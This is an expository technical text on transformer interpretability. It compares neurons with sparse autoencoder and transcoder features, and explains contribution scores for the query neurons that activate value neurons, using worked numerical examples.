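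Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls polysemanticity its direct consequence. If two neurons represent two features as $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish superposition, which concerns a whole layer, from polysemanticity, which concerns one neuron and can arise even in an untrained network.

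Some neurons may also look more polysemantic than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measures of overlap between neurons confuse shared word forms with shared meanings. The neuron in the 2020 study of keys that responded to "press" as both a verb and a noun was triggered by two meanings of a single word.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

Polysemantic neurons have led many researchers to look for other units, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break activations down into features. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

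$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j + b.$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $e_j$, the decoder vectors $d_j$ and the biases to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the second pushes most feature activations to zero. $M$ is usually several times larger than the dimension of $x$, to leave room for features in superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study, reported that the learned features were easier to describe than those of the comparison methods, especially in early layers.

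If the autoencoder reads a feed-forward layer's output, it breaks that output down after the layer has computed it, and leaves out how the layer got there. A transcoder instead predicts the layer's output from its input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot \hat{x} + b_j)\, d_j + b.$$

This is the key-value form of the feed-forward layer, with $e_j$ as the key vector, $d_j$ as the value vector and the ReLU term as the activation. A transcoder is a second feed-forward layer, usually wider, trained to use few neurons at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, one transcoder has 16,384 features, while the original layer has 9,216 gated neurons. However, the transcoder only approximates the original layer, and the rest of the model was trained without it.

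### How the original neurons compare

Ye and colleagues tested whether learned features are easier to interpret than the neurons a model already has. They examined all layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and used existing autoencoders that read feed-forward outputs. They had transcoders only for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. For a baseline, they ran the tests on transformers with random weights. Most of their measures come from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders:

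- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that a method reproduces.
- Absorption measures whether a simple concept, such as words that begin with S, spreads over several features when one should cover it.
- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few features to detect a property such as sentiment.
- In automatic interpretation, GPT-4o describes a feature from texts that activate it, then predicts which of 14 new texts will do so.
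- Spurious correlation removal checks whether zeroing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.
- RAVEL tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, while leaving others, such as its continent, alone.

The table gives the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the middle of the model. Lower is better for absorption, and higher is better for everything else:

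| Measure | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Absorption | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
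| RAVEL, other attributes unchanged | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.985 | 0.940 | – |
| RAVEL, target attribute changed | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.010 | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the neurons are about as interpretable as the learned features. Several of the scores are weak evidence either way. The neurons explain all of the variance because they are the layer. Their absorption is close to zero, but the random transformer's is too, so units can score low without being meaningful. On RAVEL, no method changes the target attribute in more than 1.2% of cases, and an edit that changes nothing also leaves the other attributes alone. The autoencoder is much better at removing spurious correlations, but Ye and colleagues warn that this score can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features they zero.

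Automatic interpretation bears most directly on the question, but its scores are hard to interpret. In the test as Ye and colleagues describe it, only two of the 14 texts activate the feature, so answering "inactive" every time would score 12/14, or 0.857, which is higher than any method in the table. The random transformer's score of 0.679 is a better baseline. The neurons score 0.031 above it and the autoencoder scores 0.103 above it, so the neurons' margin is only 30% of the autoencoder's. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons score 0.751, the autoencoder 0.817 and the random transformer 0.656, so the neurons' margin is 59% of the autoencoder's.

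Keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token raises these shares to 90% and 94%. But Ye and colleagues don't report results for a random transformer with the same cut, and its score might also rise. The error ranges for automatic interpretation are about ±0.25, larger than any of these gaps, so treating neurons and autoencoders as equivalent on that basis would mean treating trained and untrained neurons as equivalent too.

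*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a much worse result for ordinary neurons. It uses a test in which half the texts activate the neuron, so guessing scores 0.5. The neurons of a standard transformer scored 0.565, and those of a much wider one scored 0.667. An equally wide model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time scored 0.866. Ye and colleagues found no benefit from width alone in the Pythia models, where the automatic interpretation score was 0.727 with 2,048 neurons per layer and 0.693 with 20,480. If neurons are polysemantic because a layer has too few of them, adding more should help, but larger models may also have more features to represent.

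### One annotator and 200 features

Ye and colleagues also had a person judge features from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, saw the ten texts that most activated each feature, without knowing which method it came from. Features counted as superficial if they responded to something like a particular word, and as conceptual if they responded to a topic or another broader idea. There were 50 features per method:

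| Method | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The neurons and the autoencoder differ by only one in their number of uninterpretable features, but with samples of 50, each share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. The transcoder had clearly fewer uninterpretable features, mostly because more of its features were superficial. There was only one annotator, so it is unclear how far another reader would agree.

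The equal scores are also low. In the 2020 study, students found a pattern in every key they examined, but a pattern counted if it covered just three of 25 texts. Under the stricter judgement here, 72% of neurons had no clear meaning. The autoencoder did little to solve this problem in the sample, and the comparison is no evidence that most neurons are easy to interpret.

The annotator also tried to guess which method each feature came from, where chance accuracy was 25%. They were right 86% of the time for the unmodified neurons and between 13% and 28% of the time for the other three methods. The annotator recognised the neurons by their small, highly variable activations, not by what the neurons responded to.

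### The features that match no neuron

Although the two methods score similarly, many of the features they find are different. Ye and colleagues compared the transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons' value vectors in layer 13, matching each transcoder feature to the neuron with the highest cosine. They counted a pair as aligned if its cosine was above 0.9, and a feature as unaligned if its best cosine was below 0.3. By this measure, 10,835 of the 16,384 transcoder features (66%) were unaligned and only 527 were aligned. In the other direction, 41% of the neurons had no counterpart in the transcoder.

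They set these thresholds by reading the texts for ten pairs in each range of cosines. Pairs below 0.3 almost never matched in meaning, but even of those above 0.9, only a little over 60% did.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The transcoder may have separated polysemantic neurons into simpler features, which would be the intended result. Or it may have invented features that the original layer doesn't use. They say that their data cannot settle which is right. In a further sample, 14 of the unaligned transcoder features were conceptual, nearly as many as the 16 among aligned pairs. (They drew 50 of each, but their counts for the unaligned features add up to only 43.)

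Under the first explanation, an unaligned feature would have to combine many neurons, not just separate two meanings of one. If a feature combines $k$ neurons equally, and their value vectors have equal length and are at right angles, its cosine with each vector is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which falls below 0.3 only for 12 or more neurons.

Tests on untrained models support the second explanation. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. Automatic interpretation scores were similar for both in many settings. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance. They suggest that random layers may preserve or even amplify patterns already in the text. However, the random models' features tended to respond to single tokens, while those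 in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

The autoencoder's own training may also matter less than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. So the model may not use a feature even if people can describe it and the autoencoder reconstructs its input well.

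### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined the mismatch in newer models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its key and value vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of one transcoder's features were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of its feature activations. Ye and colleagues counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active, which makes the mismatch look larger than it is in use.

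The two studies also match features differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units and correct for a normalising step that Gemma applies after the feed-forward layer. Ye and colleagues search for the highest signed cosine and mention neither adjustment in their alignment analysis, so the 66% figure may be too high. The choice of layer also matters, because neuron features become common only around the middle of the model.

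To see which features reflect the original layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same value, and all other features together gave only about 0.05. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In most settings, over half of the features that appeared in both transcoders in a pair were neuron features.

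These results favour the explanation that many unaligned features are products of the transcoder's training. They are not conclusive, because the Jacobian covers only small changes and one type of transcoder also had many recurring features that matched no neuron. Training choices also affect how closely features match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors near those of neurons, the share that ended with a cosine above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

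Transcoders find some things that single neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers selected the best single unit and checked the text that activated it most. The text contained the pair for 75.6% of transcoder features and for none of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Three polysemantic neurons in that model were also active on the Russian word for "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to "red" more selectively. Ye and colleagues' first explanation describes this kind of separation, but a feature that mixed so few neurons equally would have a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 with each of them, too high to count among the 66%.

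How clear a neuron's meaning is also depends on how strongly the neuron is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit a further text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts were those that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning when strongly active and several meanings otherwise, which may be why keeping only the ten strongest neurons raised the scores in the earlier study.

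### Consequences for scoring connections

Polysemanticity affects what a connection score means, but not how it is calculated. Suppose a later neuron has the key $(3, 3)$ and responds to fruit through the first coordinate and to computers through the second. One earlier neuron writes $(2, 0)$ for fruit and another writes $(0, 2)$ for computers. From the weights alone, both connections have a strength of 6. On a text about fruit, the two earlier neurons have activations of 1 and 0, so their contributions are 6 and 0. A score that includes activations can therefore distinguish between uses of a neuron that are mixed together in a score based only on weights.

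Ranking single connections can also hide a feature that many neurons share. If twelve neurons each contribute 0.5 to a later neuron, they add 6 in total, but an unrelated neuron that contributes 1 ranks above each of them. Scoring groups of neurons would avoid this, but it requires choosing the groups first.

The same calculation can be done with transcoder features, using decoder vectors in place of value vectors and encoder vectors in place of keys. The contributions then do not add up to what the model computes, because the transcoder in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B leaves 36% of the output's variance unexplained. Neurons avoid this error if one uses the activations inside the layer. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with autoencoders often used the coordinates of the layer's output, which have no privileged basis. Switching to the activations made their circuits, the sets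 of units needed for a behaviour, about 100 times smaller.

For gated neurons, splitting by sign also helps with the problem of having two input vectors. When the gate input $g$ is large, the activation is roughly $g\,u$, where $u$ is the linear term, and its gradient with respect to the layer's input is

$$u\,k^{\text{gate}} + g\,k^{\text{lin}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, this points along $k^{\text{lin}} + k^{\text{gate}}$. If $u$ is −3 instead, it points along $k^{\text{lin}} - k^{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore use one combined key vector for positive activations and another for negative ones. The approximation works well for strong activations whose gate and linear terms are similar in size, but is less reliable for weak activations.

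## Scoring the earlier neurons that activate a value neuron

A value neuron can raise the probability of "basketball" after "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" only if something in the text activates it. Yu and Ananiadou use the term "query neurons" for the earlier neurons that help activate it through what they write to the residual stream. A query neuron may not directly raise the probability of "basketball", so the log-probability score used to find value neurons can miss it.

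In *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* (2023), an early version of the same work, Yu, Yang and colleagues point out that every feed-forward neuron outside the last layer can play both roles, acting directly on the prediction and also on later neurons. Editing such a neuron's value vector to change a fact may therefore change which later neurons are active.

### One term for each earlier component

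The score follows from the formula for the pre-activation. Let $n$ be a feed-forward value neuron with folded key vector $\tilde{k}_n$. Let $s$ be a neuron in an earlier layer, at the same token position, with activation $a_s$ and value vector $v_s$. The contribution score of $s$ for $n$ is

$$C_{s \to n} = \frac{a_s\,(\tilde{k}_n \cdot v_s)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Attention neurons get the same kind of score, and embeddings and upstream biases are treated as vectors with an activation of 1. The scores of everything in the stream and the value neuron's own bias add up exactly to that neuron's pre-activation $z_n$.

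The inner product compares the upstream neuron's value vector with the value neuron's key vector. Earlier neurons that promote the same token as the value neuron resemble it in what they write, but they may not activate it, because a neuron's key can point in a quite different direction from its value vector.

A small example shows the difference. Take a value neuron with key $(1, -1, 2)$ and value vector $(0, 5, 0)$ in a model that uses RMSNorm, leave out the biases, and set $\sigma$ to 1 for simplicity. Three earlier neurons write to the stream:

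| Earlier neuron | Value vector | Activation | Inner product with key | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The contributions add up to 0, so the value neuron stays off. Neuron A matches the key best, but B contributes three times as much because it is more active. A score computed from weights alone, such as Wang's absolute cosine, would put A first and rank B and C equally. Neuron C keeps the value neuron off, and it writes in exactly the same direction as the value neuron.

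### From value neurons back to the words of the prompt

In Yu and Ananiadou's example, the last token is "of", while the name "Tim Duncan" comes several positions earlier. A feed-forward neuron writes only to its own position, so a neuron active on the name can reach a value neuron at "of" only through attention. Their procedure for one sentence therefore has two kinds of target:

1. Select the value neurons by their log-probability scores, 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons per sentence.
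2. For each feed-forward value neuron, take the inner product of its key vector with each output in the stream that reaches it. This shows which attention neurons and earlier feed-forward neurons activate it at the last position.
3. For each attention value neuron, take the inner product of its key vector, a row of the value matrix $W_V$, with the outputs of feed-forward neurons in earlier layers. An attention neuron reads from every position, so this covers the neurons active on "Tim Duncan" as well.
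4. Weight these scores, sum them across positions and value neurons, and rank the earlier neurons by the totals.

The formula for an attention neuron's activation determines where the weights belong. Suppose neuron $s$ is active at position $p$, and attention neuron $m$ carries information from there to the last position $T$. The contribution of $s$ to the activation of $m$ is

$$C_{(s,p) \to m} = \alpha_{T,p}\; \frac{a_{s,p}\,(\tilde{k}_m \cdot v_s)}{\sigma(x_p)},$$

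where $a_{s,p}$ is the neuron's activation at its own position and $\alpha_{T,p}$ is the attention weight of the head that contains $m$. The attention weight is the same for all neurons at one position, so it doesn't affect their order for a given attention neuron. It matters between positions. If a neuron at "can" (the tokeniser splits "Duncan" into "Dun" and "can") scores 8 before weighting and one at "sport" scores 2, attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6 turn these into 0.8 and 1.2.

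The terminology makes it easy to leave out the activation. In the 2023 version, a "subvalue" is a value vector multiplied by its activation, so an inner product with a subvalue includes both. But *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) describes an inner product between one neuron's "FFN value" and another's "FFN key", using these names for the weight vectors alone. Taken literally, that score is the same on every text. Only the version with the activation divides the value neuron's input on a particular text among the earlier neurons.

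The formula also treats the attention weights as given, although earlier neurons help to determine them. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters in the 16-layer Wikipedia model, using the prompt "The capital of France is". In the upper layers, attention from the token "France" makes "Paris" more likely than "London". The researchers removed each earlier output from the stream at "France" in turn and recomputed the last attention layer's contribution from that token. Almost every earlier output affected the gap between "Paris" and "London" when the attention weights were allowed to change, but with the weights held fixed, the original input vector at "France" mattered far more than anything else. A contribution score also holds the weights fixed, so it misses neurons that work by changing where a head attends. This was a single prompt, but it suggests that such neurons could be common.

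### Adding up over several value neurons

A contribution of 2 to one value neuron may matter more to the prediction than a contribution of 2 to another. To combine targets, one needs a common unit, and Yu and colleagues suggest dividing up each value neuron's own score. If a value neuron has a log-probability score of 5 and an activation of 3, and two sources supply 2 and 1 of that activation, the sources get 3.33 and 1.67 of the 5. In general, source $s$ gets

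$$S_n(w)\,\frac{C_{s \to n}}{a_n},$$

and one can add these shares over all the value neurons.

Dividing by the activation also gives the correct sign when the activation is negative. An attention neuron or a gated neuron can help the answer with a negative activation, which subtracts a value vector that opposes the answer. The earlier neurons that help to activate it then have negative contributions. If the activation is −3 and one source contributes −2, that source gets two-thirds of the score. Ranking sources by inner product, largest first, would put that source near the bottom, below neurons that make the activation less negative.

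The shares become unstable when large contributions cancel. Suppose a value neuron has a score of 1 and an activation of 0.1, made up of 10 from one source and −9.9 from another. Their shares are 100 and −99. In the three-neuron example, the activation is 0, so the shares are undefined. A value neuron with a high score usually has a large activation, which avoids the worst cases.

If the targets include only helpful value neurons, the scoring also misses any earlier neuron that helps by suppressing a later one that promotes a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues therefore examined helpful and unhelpful targets separately. For 1,000 sentences, they took the active neurons in one of the upper feed-forward layers of the Wikipedia model and summed the inner products of those neurons with each earlier layer's output.

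Attention layers mostly had positive scores, which Yu and colleagues take to mean that these layers strengthen helpful neurons. Feed-forward layers seemed to work more by weakening unhelpful neurons. The curves for other target layers looked similar. Because Yu and colleagues counted only neurons that were still active, their figures leave out neurons that were suppressed completely.

### Whether the nonlinearity changes the ranking

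The contributions add up to the value neuron's pre-activation, $z_n$, but the stream receives its activation, $f(z_n)$. Ranking the earlier neurons by contribution ignores $f$. Yu and colleagues analyze only active ReLU neurons, whose activation equals their pre-activation. In other cases, $f$ can change the ranking, as the three-neuron example shows.

The table gives the change in the value neuron's activation when one earlier neuron is missing. In the last column, some other component adds 6 to the pre-activation, so the value neuron starts out strongly active:

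| Missing neuron | Contribution | ReLU, pre-activation 0 | GELU, pre-activation 0 | GELU, pre-activation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −1.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.00 | −0.004 | −3.00 |
| C | −4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With ReLU and a pre-activation of 0, removing A or B makes no difference because the value neuron is already off. With GELU, removing A has a larger effect than removing B, even though B has the higher contribution score. GELU dips to about −0.17 near a pre-activation of −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the pre-activation becomes more negative. Without A the pre-activation is −1, close to the bottom of the dip, and without B it is −3, where the output is almost zero again. When the value neuron is strongly active, the changes in its activation match the contribution scores almost exactly.

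How wrong the ranking can be depends on the activation function. ReLU never decreases, so it cannot reverse the order of two effects, but it can make them equal. If a value neuron has a pre-activation of 2, removing a neuron that contributes 5 or one that contributes 8 reduces its activation to 0, and removing both has no further effect. GELU can reverse the order only if removing a neuron takes the pre-activation below −0.75. When it does, both resulting activations are between −0.17 and 0, so the error is small for a value neuron whose activation was, say, 6.

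For feed-forward neurons without gates, ranking by contribution is reasonable as long as the value neuron is strongly active and no single contribution is much larger than the value neuron's pre-activation. These conditions aren't needed when the targets are attention neurons, because an attention neuron applies no nonlinearity to its inner products. Yu and Ananiadou use attention neurons as targets to find query neurons in the early layers.

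### Two effects of normalisation

Dividing by the shared $\sigma(x)$ does not change the order of contributions to one value neuron, but using an uncentred key vector can give the wrong order. Suppose the model in the example used layer normalisation instead of RMSNorm. An earlier neuron that wrote $(1, 1, 1)$ would have no effect on the value neuron, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean. However, the inner product of $(1, 1, 1)$ with the key $(1, -1, 2)$ is 2. Its inner product with the centred key, which is about $(0.33, -1.67, 1.33)$, is correctly 0.

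Yu and colleagues rescale the key vectors but don't centre them. They plotted the inner products of whole residual streams with the keys before normalisation against those after it, and found a roughly linear relationship. This supports their shortcut for whole streams, but a single neuron whose value vector has a large mean could still get a misleading score. Centring the keys removes this problem and takes almost no extra computation.

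Removing a neuron to check its score also changes the denominator, the root mean square of the stream. For example, if one neuron wrote $(3, 0)$ and another wrote $(0, 4)$, the stream is $(3, 4)$, and the second neuron contributes 0 to the pre-activation of a value neuron with key $(1, 0)$. But removing the second neuron lowers the root mean square from 3.54 to 2.12, which raises the value neuron's pre-activation from 0.85 to 1.41. Removing one neuron among hundreds of thousands changes the denominator very little, but removing many at once can change it noticeably.

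### Gated value neurons

A gated neuron's activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g) \times u$, where $g$ is its gate input and $u$ is its linear term. This product does not split into one contribution per earlier output. Suppose neuron P adds 3 to the gate input and nothing to the linear term, while Q adds 2 to the linear term and nothing to the gate input. The activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(3) \times 2 \approx 5.72$. Removing either neuron would make it 0, so each one seems to account for all of it.

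One way to divide the activation is the halving rule in RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues use. If $g_s$ and $u_s$ are what source $s$ adds to the two inputs, the rule gives it the credit

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{g_s u + u_s g}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

Leaving out biases, these credits always add up to the activation. They are still not fixed properties of the sources, as adding a third neuron, R, makes clear:

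| Source | Added to gate input | Added to linear term | Credit without R | Credit with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 2.86 | −1.47 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| R | 1 | −3 | – | −6.38 |
| Activation | | | 5.72 | −3.93 |

P writes the same vector in both cases, but its credit changes sign because R has made the linear term negative. Opening the gate now makes the neuron subtract its value vector. Scoring the sources by the gate input alone would count R as helping to activate the neuron, even though R reversed its output. No score for one source at a time can fully capture this interaction, and any rule for dividing the product among the sources is partly a convention.

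This affects some of the evidence for query neurons, because Llama-7B has gated neurons. In their arithmetic study, Yu and Ananiadou describe Llama-7B's feed-forward layers with equations that give each neuron only one key vector. For the prompt "3+5=", which the model completes with "8", they find three important feed-forward neurons, in layers 19, 25 and 28, that all promote "8" or "eight". According to their inner products, the neuron in layer 19 helps activate the other two, and the one in layer 25 helps activate the one in layer 28.

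They then tested for such chains on other one-digit additions and subtractions by disabling one important neuron and measuring the activations of the others. This test doesn't depend on the choice of key vector. For each prompt, they disabled one of the top 99 neurons, chosen from the lowest layer that contained any of them. The activations of the others fell by 15.8% on average. When they considered only the top ten neurons, activations fell by 4.4%, perhaps because the lowest of the ten is usually in a later layer. Disabling a single attention head in layer 17 reduced the activations of the top ten by 77.1%. The important neurons help to activate each other, but attention seems to supply most of their input. Yu and Ananiadou report the same mechanism in GPT-J, whose neurons have no gates.

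### The same score with features and gradients

Researchers have since applied the contribution score to other units, such as transcoder features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) stresses that the formula separates a fixed connection between two features from a number that depends on the text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same formula and mentions a 2025 proposal to make the scores more reliable by adding a Jacobian term.

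Gradients can also extend the score by measuring an earlier neuron's effect on the answer through the value neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this with RelP in the Pythia models, whose neurons use GELU without gates. GELU multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1, which RelP treats as a constant, as it does the sigmoid factor in Swish. All contributions to one neuron then shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Contributions shrink more when the neuron is nearly off than when it is strongly active, which helps when adding up scores over several targets.

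Gradient methods can either include or block paths through later feed-forward layers. The 2026 paper blocks these paths in its main analysis, so a neuron gets no credit for activating a later feed-forward neuron. This would undervalue many query neurons. But leaving the paths open gives both the query neuron and the value neuron credit for the same effect on the answer. According to the paper, no choice is clearly unbiased.

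In Pythia-1B, the two versions shared 42 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the choice of version mainly affects the lower-ranked neurons. The ranking covered 400 examples of one grammatical task, and a factual task might rely more on chains of feed-forward neurons.

### Attention heads that activate a chosen neuron

One can also score a whole attention head by taking the inner product of its output with a later neuron's key vector. The head's output already includes the attention weights and the activations of its attention neurons, so apart from normalisation, this score equals the sum of those neurons' contributions. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used it in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* to find out why a neuron that predicts a particular word is active in some contexts.

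They first looked for what they call next-token neurons, whose value vectors have a large inner product with the embedding of one token. In GPT-2 large, they took the top 40 such neurons from each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They then removed as much as they could from the start of each prompt while keeping at least 80% of the activation. On each prompt, they counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean across heads.

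Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One neuron that predicts "as" received strong input from a particular head in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For a neuron that predicts "number", one head activated it in rankings ("debuted at number one") and another in identification ("passport number"). Each neuron's output favours the same word in all of its contexts, so these differences can't be found from its value vector alone.

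To check how common this is, Neo and colleagues selected heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts. They asked GPT-4 to explain what the active prompts had in common, and then to predict from the explanation alone whether the head would be active on each of ten new prompts. The score is the average of the share of GPT-4's "active" labels that were correct and the share of its "inactive" labels that were correct. The mean for GPT-2 large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, which suggests that clear examples like "passport number" are unusual. GPT-4's limits account for part of the low score. For instance, it failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases, because each prompt repeats a different phrase.

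Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, this probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on other prompts. The differences were statistically clear but small compared with the original probabilities. Other heads may activate the same neuron in the same contexts, or take over when one is missing, so a head can have a high contribution score even if removing it has little effect on the answer. The study also covers only texts on which the neurons are most active, so different heads may matter at ordinary levels of activation.

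### What query neurons look like

Value neurons are fairly easy to recognise because their top tokens often include the answer. Most query neurons have readable top tokens only after an attention head has transformed their value vectors. Yu and Ananiadou call these neurons "hidden-interpretable".

In the arithmetic study's example, "3+5=", a neuron in layer 12 has "rd", "quarters" and "Constraint" among its top tokens, which hardly suggest a number. After attention layer 15 transforms the neuron's output, its top token is "III". Yu and Ananiadou found this neuron by scoring the transformed outputs against the key of the value neuron in layer 19. They report that the other high-scoring neurons at "3" and "5" behave the same way. The embeddings of "3" and "5" also become readable only after the transformation.

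For "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", Yu and Ananiadou trace a path with three kinds of neuron:

| Neuron | Position | Role | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layer 5 | "can" | query | "basketball", "NBA", "Jazz", "court" |
| Attention, layer 15 | from "can" to "of" | value and query | "basketball", "NBA", "basket", "wings" |
| Feed-forward, layer 22 | "of" | value | "Jazz", "basketball", "rock", "hockey" |

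Yu and Ananiadou describe the first neuron as hidden-interpretable, so its tokens are presumably those that appear after the attention transformation. The last neuron is polysemantic, since it promotes kinds of music as well as sports. The path begins at "can", which has no connection to basketball on its own. They think earlier attention layers have already combined it with "Tim" and "Dun", but they did not check this. The contribution scores explain how the layer 5 neuron can activate the later ones, but not how the model recognised the player.

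Transforming a vector before reading it also gives a researcher more chances to find a familiar word. Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and each one turns the same value vector into a different list of tokens. If someone tried all of them and kept the clearest list, even a random vector might look meaningful. A fairer test would choose the head in advance, for example the one that carries most of the neuron's contribution, and compare its token list with those from random vectors put through the same head.

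Query neurons may also be more specific to individual sentences than value neurons are. Query neurons in early layers could respond to particular words in a prompt, such as a player's name, while many prompts with similar answers activate the same value neurons.

Low overlap between the query neurons of different sentences could come partly from the scoring. A query neuron's total depends on which value neurons serve as targets, on the attention weights and on activations at several positions, all of which change from one sentence to the next. Two sentences could therefore have different top-ranked query neurons even if many of the same neurons were active in both. Comparing paraphrases of a single fact would help separate the effect of the scoring from real differences in which neurons are active, because the subject and the answer would stay the same while the wording changed.

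## Scoring connections from weights and activation statistics

A contribution score ranks the earlier neurons that drive a value neuron on one text, and the ranking can change from text to text. To describe how a model's neurons connect in general, we need a score that does not depend on a single input. Two papers from the summer of 2026 each propose one. Wang computes a "coupling coefficient" from the weights alone. Knittel and Pfister combine the weights with a measure of how much each upstream neuron's activation varies over a sample of text.

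### From composition scores to the coupling coefficient

A later layer can respond directly to an earlier layer's output, so one can multiply the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. For two neurons, the virtual weight is the inner product of the upstream neuron's value vector and the downstream neuron's key vector.

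For two attention heads it is a whole matrix, and comparing connections requires a single number. Elhage and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They divided the norm of the product by the norms of the two original matrices and called the result a composition score. Each pair of heads has three such scores, because an earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, its keys or the values it copies. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, only the connection through the keys was significant, and only for one head in the first layer. (Their first diagram of these scores contained an error from a bug in their own software, which they later corrected.)

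Wang applies the same formula to every component that writes to the stream or reads from it. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ the reader's input matrix, the coupling coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}.$$

For two neurons, $R$ is the key vector $k$ written as a single row, and $W$ is the value vector $v$ written as a single column. Their product is one number, $k \cdot v$, whose Frobenius norm is its absolute value. The norm of a single row or column is the vector's length. The formula therefore becomes

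$$\kappa = \frac{|k \cdot v|}{\lVert k \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert} = |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors.

With larger matrices, $\kappa^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions the reader uses and those the writer uses. Suppose a reader responds equally to $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and a neuron writes $(1, 0, 0)$. The squared cosines are 1 and 0, so $\kappa^2$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is about 0.71. None of the seven models Wang examined has gated neurons, but the formula could cover a gated neuron, with its gate and linear vectors as the two rows of $R$.

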